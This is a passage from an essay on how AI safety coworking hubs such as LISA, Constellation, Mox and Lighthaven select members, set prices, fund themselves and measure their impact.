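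The two aims can coexist if fit means caring about the problem, listening to criticism and being considerate in a shared office. LISA, for example, looked for humility and curiosity in residents, and a person can have both while holding almost any view about which research will work. But assessors may find it easier to see humility in people who already agree with them.

Some of LISA's procedures push towards agreement, whatever its assessors intend. Member organisations that advise on admissions are likely to understand their own kind of work best. If a few mentors write references for many of the applicants, their favourites may share the same blind spots. Fox and colleagues also promised to keep tracking which areas people saw as more or less impactful, and to adjust LISA's support to match. If the prevailing view is wrong, this misdirects support across the whole building at once.

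A hub that judges applicants one at a time can make reasonable choices and still end up with members who all have the same idea. To avoid this, it has to consider the mix as well, and sometimes prefer a slightly weaker applicant who is trying something nobody else there is trying.

### What reputation does to newcomers

Selecting by reputation is hardest on people who haven't had time to build one. Pace's habit of reading public writing gave an unknown person with a good blog some chance. But he also relied on references from people he trusted, which put newcomers at a disadvantage because they are the least likely to know any of those people.

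LISA's founders, Fox and colleagues, wrote that many strong people finish MATS or a relevant PhD and still struggle to find a job in the field. Yet they wanted support to go mostly to people with established mentors or collaborators, or with an exceptional record and the right mentality. They expected these researchers to work well with others. This preference can leave out capable people who lack both the connections and the record, even though they might gain the most from a desk.

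Reputation also affects how newcomers behave once they arrive. One person Pace interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was working out how rewards were handed out, because the questions sounded the same. Pace remembered somebody joining the offices to look for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known thinkers. When he asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted to replicate, they said they didn't know much about Yudkowsky and were repeating something a colleague often said.

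Pace thought the field gave out reputations too quickly. In his view, people who showed any intelligent thought were soon regarded as great researchers whom others should learn from, though by his count fewer than a dozen had produced really great work. If he was right, a hub that selects by reputation is partly selecting people who got noticed early.

Many MATS participants used the offices for two and a half months. Pace would rather have met them at a workshop of about four days, thought through problems with them and then invested in a smaller number. This would give an unknown researcher four days to make an impression, which is better than being judged without a reference. But the choice would depend heavily on the taste of whoever ran the workshop, and an applicant whom Pace misjudged would have had no famous employer or large grant to point to.

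## What happens when a hub lets more people in?

A hub can widen access by charging a fee, admitting guests, holding public events or running fixed-term fellowships. Mox, in San Francisco, has done all four since it opened in February 2025. It grew out of Manifund, a charity run by Austin Chen that passes donations on to projects. In *Mox, a coworking & events space in SF* (2025), Chen recalled asking leaders at Constellation, FAR Labs and elsewhere why all the AI safety hubs were in Berkeley when so much of the important work on AI was in San Francisco. They liked the idea of a San Francisco hub but hoped somebody else would start it, so Chen started Mox.

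### Mox's first year

In a March 2026 fundraising post, Mox said it supports people and organisations that expect AI to transform the world soon, have a strong thesis about what it would mean for the world to go well, and are working on a project that Mox thinks credibly advances that thesis. The conditions don't include a track record, references or any particular view of AI safety, and Mox's private offices have housed an animal welfare group and a company building "a preschool for robots". But Mox decides what counts as credible, so it can still turn people away.

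Mox charges $800 a month for a dedicated desk and $3,200 for its cheapest private office, which holds four people. Ordinary coworking costs less, and one member was paying $280 a month in 2025. Mox has also offered a membership for "occasional visitors", which seems to be its closest option to a day pass.

By March 2026, Mox had 183 members, and 50 to 80 people came in on a typical day. It had held 377 events in a year and given free access to 144 guests. The building has room for more than 300 desks, so it was about three-quarters empty on a typical day. Mox therefore lost little by admitting one more person, whereas a full hub has to choose between applicants.

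Mox was taking in about $100,000 a month and spending about $130,000, mostly on staff and the building. The shortfall was roughly $160 a month per member, although it came partly from events that non-members attend free or cheaply. Donors quickly gave the $450,000 Mox had asked for, and Mox expected to cover its running costs by the end of 2026.

Its finances still looked fragile that autumn. Chen wrote on the EA Forum that Manifund had about $400,000 in unrestricted funds, enough to keep all its projects going for three to six months, and that the runway was this short mainly because of Mox. Manifund is also in litigation with the FTX estate over a $500,000 grant, more than its unrestricted funds.

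Coefficient Giving has never given Manifund a grant, so Omega's complaint about sharing a building with the main funder applies less to Mox than to Constellation. It still partly applies, because Manifund is itself a small funder that moves about $10 million a year. If Mox raised $1.2 million in 2026, it planned to spend $150,000 of it sponsoring members whose work it admired, who would then have depended on their landlord's opinion of them.

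The shortage of money also affects who gets an office. Chen warned in 2025 that without donations Mox would look for clients who could pay well rather than clients who shared its aims. A year later, in comments on Mox's fundraising page, *An incubator & community space in SF*, he wrote that the team was spending a lot of its time on "random opportunities to pay our bills", such as leasing offices to tech startups. Mox still wanted to keep choosing tenants for its private offices by fit rather than by what the market would pay, but it can do so only while someone else covers the lost rent.

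Useful chance meetings are less likely when a building has fewer AI safety organisations. In notes on its 2026 strategy, Mox said it lacked Constellation's density of AI safety offices and asked how much more it offered tenants than an ordinary WeWork. It also asked how far to "climb the prestige ladder" with leading organisations, how far to build a warm, open community, and whether the two aims conflicted.

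Joel Becker of METR, who supports Mox and lives with Chen and with Mox's director, thought that if Constellation opened a San Francisco office, that office would by default become the main place for safety work in the city, and Chen agreed. So even people who like Mox expect researchers to prefer the more selective hub, perhaps because other researchers are already there.

A broad membership can also make existing members more guarded. In 2025 Chen hoped to house Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chris Leong, a small donor to Mox, suggested he reconsider after people from Epoch founded Mechanize, a company that aims to speed up the automation of work. Chen replied that both organizations had decided to go elsewhere, but that he would have been happy to work with them because Mox was "not very doom-y" and there were many ways to do good.

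Leong answered that a safety researcher might let slip something useful for building more powerful AI, and a neighbour with different aims might use it. Leong would have been glad to see Epoch at one of Manifund's conferences but didn't want it as a permanent neighbour. The distinction is reasonable, because people can watch what they say for a weekend much more easily than at lunch every day. But applying it requires a hub to judge its members' loyalties, which Mox had hoped to do less of.

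### Guests, events and fellowships

In October 2025, Mox announced that staff of partner organisations could visit free twice a month. During a visit they have the same rights as members, and Mox fast-tracks their membership applications. The programme had 19 partners by March 2026, including Redwood Research, FAR.AI and MATS. Mox says the programme suits people who occasionally visit San Francisco, or who already have an office and want somewhere to go on evenings and weekends.

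The programme is presumably cheap to run, since the building has so many spare desks. But most of the people it helps already have a job or a training place in the field, and an unemployed newcomer has to pay. Mox does invite people who work on AI safety in other cities to get in touch, even if their employer isn't a partner.

Public events do more for people without connections. Around May 2026, Mox held an AI safety coworking day open to anyone who registered, and about 35 people signed up. Visitors could talk to Chen and two other people from the field during office hours, so a stranger could meet a funder by filling in a form, which is hard to do at most hubs. Later that month, Mox held another coworking day, this one only for members, and the hosts had to approve each registration.

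Most of Mox's events are free or cheap, and it expected them to bring in only about 10% of its revenue in 2026. Charging more would help cover its costs but might change who comes. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* quotes an organiser called Smitty, who went to fewer AI safety meetups as they became bigger, fancier and more expensive. In the same piece, Chen wrote that Mox had debated how fancy its events should be and whether to charge for them. He also worried that AI safety spaces were starting to feel like "a cutthroat tournament", in which people had to compete even for a room in a group house.

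An open invitation doesn't guarantee a useful mix of people either. Chen has found it fairly easy to get any 100 people to a talk in San Francisco but much harder to get the most relevant 100, many of whom are busy at AI companies. An organiser has to invite those people by name, which brings back some of the selection a public event was supposed to avoid.

A hub that hosts fellowships can let other organisations choose who comes in. Mox hosted five residencies in its first year. They included 30 fellows developing AI tools for human reasoning, 17 fellows doing AI safety research across disciplines, and ten startups in two rounds of an accelerator called Seldon Lab. Outside organisations ran most of these programmes and paid Mox for the space. This brought new people to Mox without Mox having to assess each one, though the outside organisations still screened applicants.

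Mox has also begun to select people itself. Manifund and Mox opened applications for Surplus, a three-month incubator for software startups that was due to start in late July 2026. It offers seed funding, and the criteria for founders include being humble, fast, honest and willing to take out the trash. Applicants don't need to know anybody to have these qualities, but they are probably hard to show on a form.

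Fellowships that pay a living wage are the most expensive way to widen access. Constellation's Astra Fellowship pays a stipend of $42,000 over five months, enough to rent a dedicated desk at Mox for more than four years. The stipend is probably worth more than the desk to a person with no savings, who couldn't afford to spend the day at even a cheap desk. A hub can fund only a few people this way at a time, so it has to select them carefully.

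### Choosing residents and meeting outsiders

After the Lightcone Offices, Lightcone turned to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Lighthaven mostly hosts conferences and other programmes, and it charges for most things. According to Chen, it took in $1.8 million in 2024. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own team, work there permanently, while about 100 had lasting access to the old offices.

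Habryka credits the charges with making relations there less sycophantic. This is probably because people who depend on the hosts' goodwill for a free desk, meals and introductions have a motive to flatter them, or at least to keep quiet about their mistakes. Paying customers are freer to complain about the food or criticise the hosts' research.

Fees may not fully explain the drop in flattery. It could also have fallen because Lighthaven has far fewer permanent residents than the old offices had, or because the rush of FTX money that worried Habryka in 2022 was over. The comparison also comes from the person who runs the venue.

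Habryka also describes Lighthaven as "a lot more curated, and a lot less insular" than the old offices. It can be both because a hub can select its residents more strictly than its visitors. Lightcone feels good about supporting everyone in its small group of residents, and expects to add to it very slowly. Its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities who would never have had a desk at the old offices, and the residents hear their ideas.

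It makes sense to treat residents and conference guests differently. A resident takes up a desk for years and affects everybody nearby, so a bad choice is harmful and awkward to reverse, while a bad conference guest leaves when the event ends. At the old offices, Lightcone had made lasting commitments to some people it came to regret supporting, and members still didn't mix much with outsiders.

This arrangement deals better with stale ideas than with gatekeeping. Outsiders at a conference can argue with residents and may hear about a job, but they may have to buy a ticket, and they miss the months of ordinary contact in which people learn whom to trust and which employers to avoid. Mox has gone further by keeping both its membership and its events fairly open, but it has found them harder to fund than it expected.

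### Whom each price excludes

FAR Labs relies on members' dues for its running costs, which include lunch and dinner every day. In 2023 it was aiming to fund the office entirely from dues. FAR.AI doesn't list the price in its description of the programme.

An organisation can budget for these dues and ask a funder to cover them, but an independent researcher between grants has to pay from savings or leave when the four free weeks run out. Those weeks still help, since they give a newcomer time to meet people before paying.

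LISA has relied more on grants. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records £1,268,000 in general support, which is more than its two earlier grants to LISA combined and brings the total to about £2.5 million. Such grants make it easier to charge people according to what they can afford, as LISA promised its long-term residents in 2023. But LISA no longer lists resident membership, so it is unclear who can get a reduced rate now. Anyone who asks for one has to explain their finances to the people deciding whether to admit them, and some would rather not apply.

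These rates would be hard to maintain if the grants shrank. When LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, it wanted someone to find more donors and develop other sources of income, and fees are an obvious one.

Mox's prices are subsidised too, but a dedicated desk still costs $9,600 a year. The $150,000 it hoped to spend on sponsoring members would have paid for about 15 desks for a year. Chen knew that higher prices might fix Mox's losses, but wrote in 2025 that he was "somewhat allergic" to them. He also thought coworking spaces were generally bad businesses, because most of the benefit goes to the tenants.

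People who get a free desk may still need money from elsewhere to live on. Constellation's visiting fellows, for example, get no stipend. People new to the field are often both unknown and short of money, so a hub that charges a fee instead of asking for a reference may still exclude them.

### Do hubs get results?

Constellation publishes testimonials from four former programme participants who now work at OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research. Gabe Wu, at OpenAI, says he learned more about one topic in four weeks there than in any similar period. Felix Binder, who came from cognitive science and is now at Meta, says he probably wouldn't have reached the same position without Constellation and the Astra Fellowship. Alex Mallen, who joined Redwood after the Visiting Fellowship, says he might have got the job anyway, though probably not within the year.

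Three of the four work at companies that build advanced AI. People who want safety researchers inside those companies will count this as a success, but Habryka might not, because he suspected that safety-minded people had helped those companies.

There is less evidence of LISA's impact. In early 2025 it named the organisations and programmes in its building, but the list doesn't show what they would have done in another office. The new chief executive's duties included analysing LISA's impact, but there seem to be no published figures for what its members have achieved because of LISA.

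Mox surveyed its members in August 2025 and published three enthusiastic replies, but it didn't report how many people answered or what the rest thought. Its other figures count people and events, but an event can be popular without doing much good. Becker, for example, thought there was about a 50% chance that a hackathon with METR wouldn't have happened without Mox, but he also thought it hadn't been very helpful, and he blamed METR for that. Few people in this debate estimate what would have happened otherwise, and even fewer say that their own event was disappointing.

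Even with better surveys, a hub's success rate would partly reflect whom it chose to admit. Suppose a selective hub admits 100 people, and the only ones who find work in AI safety are the 80 who would have found it without the hub. An open hub also admits 100 people, of whom 20 would have found such work without it and 40 do with its help. The selective hub can advertise a success rate of 80% and the open hub only 40%, although the open hub helped 20 people into the field and the selective hub helped nobody.

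Constellation's figure of over 80% for the first Astra cohort could mean that the fellowship was very useful, or that Constellation was very good at choosing people who would have succeeded anyway. To find out which, somebody would have to follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place and see how many found similar work. No hub appears to have published such a comparison.

Testimonials have a similar gap because a hub asks for them from people who did well and are still on good terms with it. People who were unhappy have usually left, and people who expected to be rejected may never have applied.

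The hubs also differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison. Constellation has received over $20 million from its main funder and is in Berkeley, near the field's older organisations. Mox is less than two years old and is across the bay, with a much smaller budget. If Constellation's members produced better research, the cause could be its admission rules, its money, its neighbours or its earlier start.
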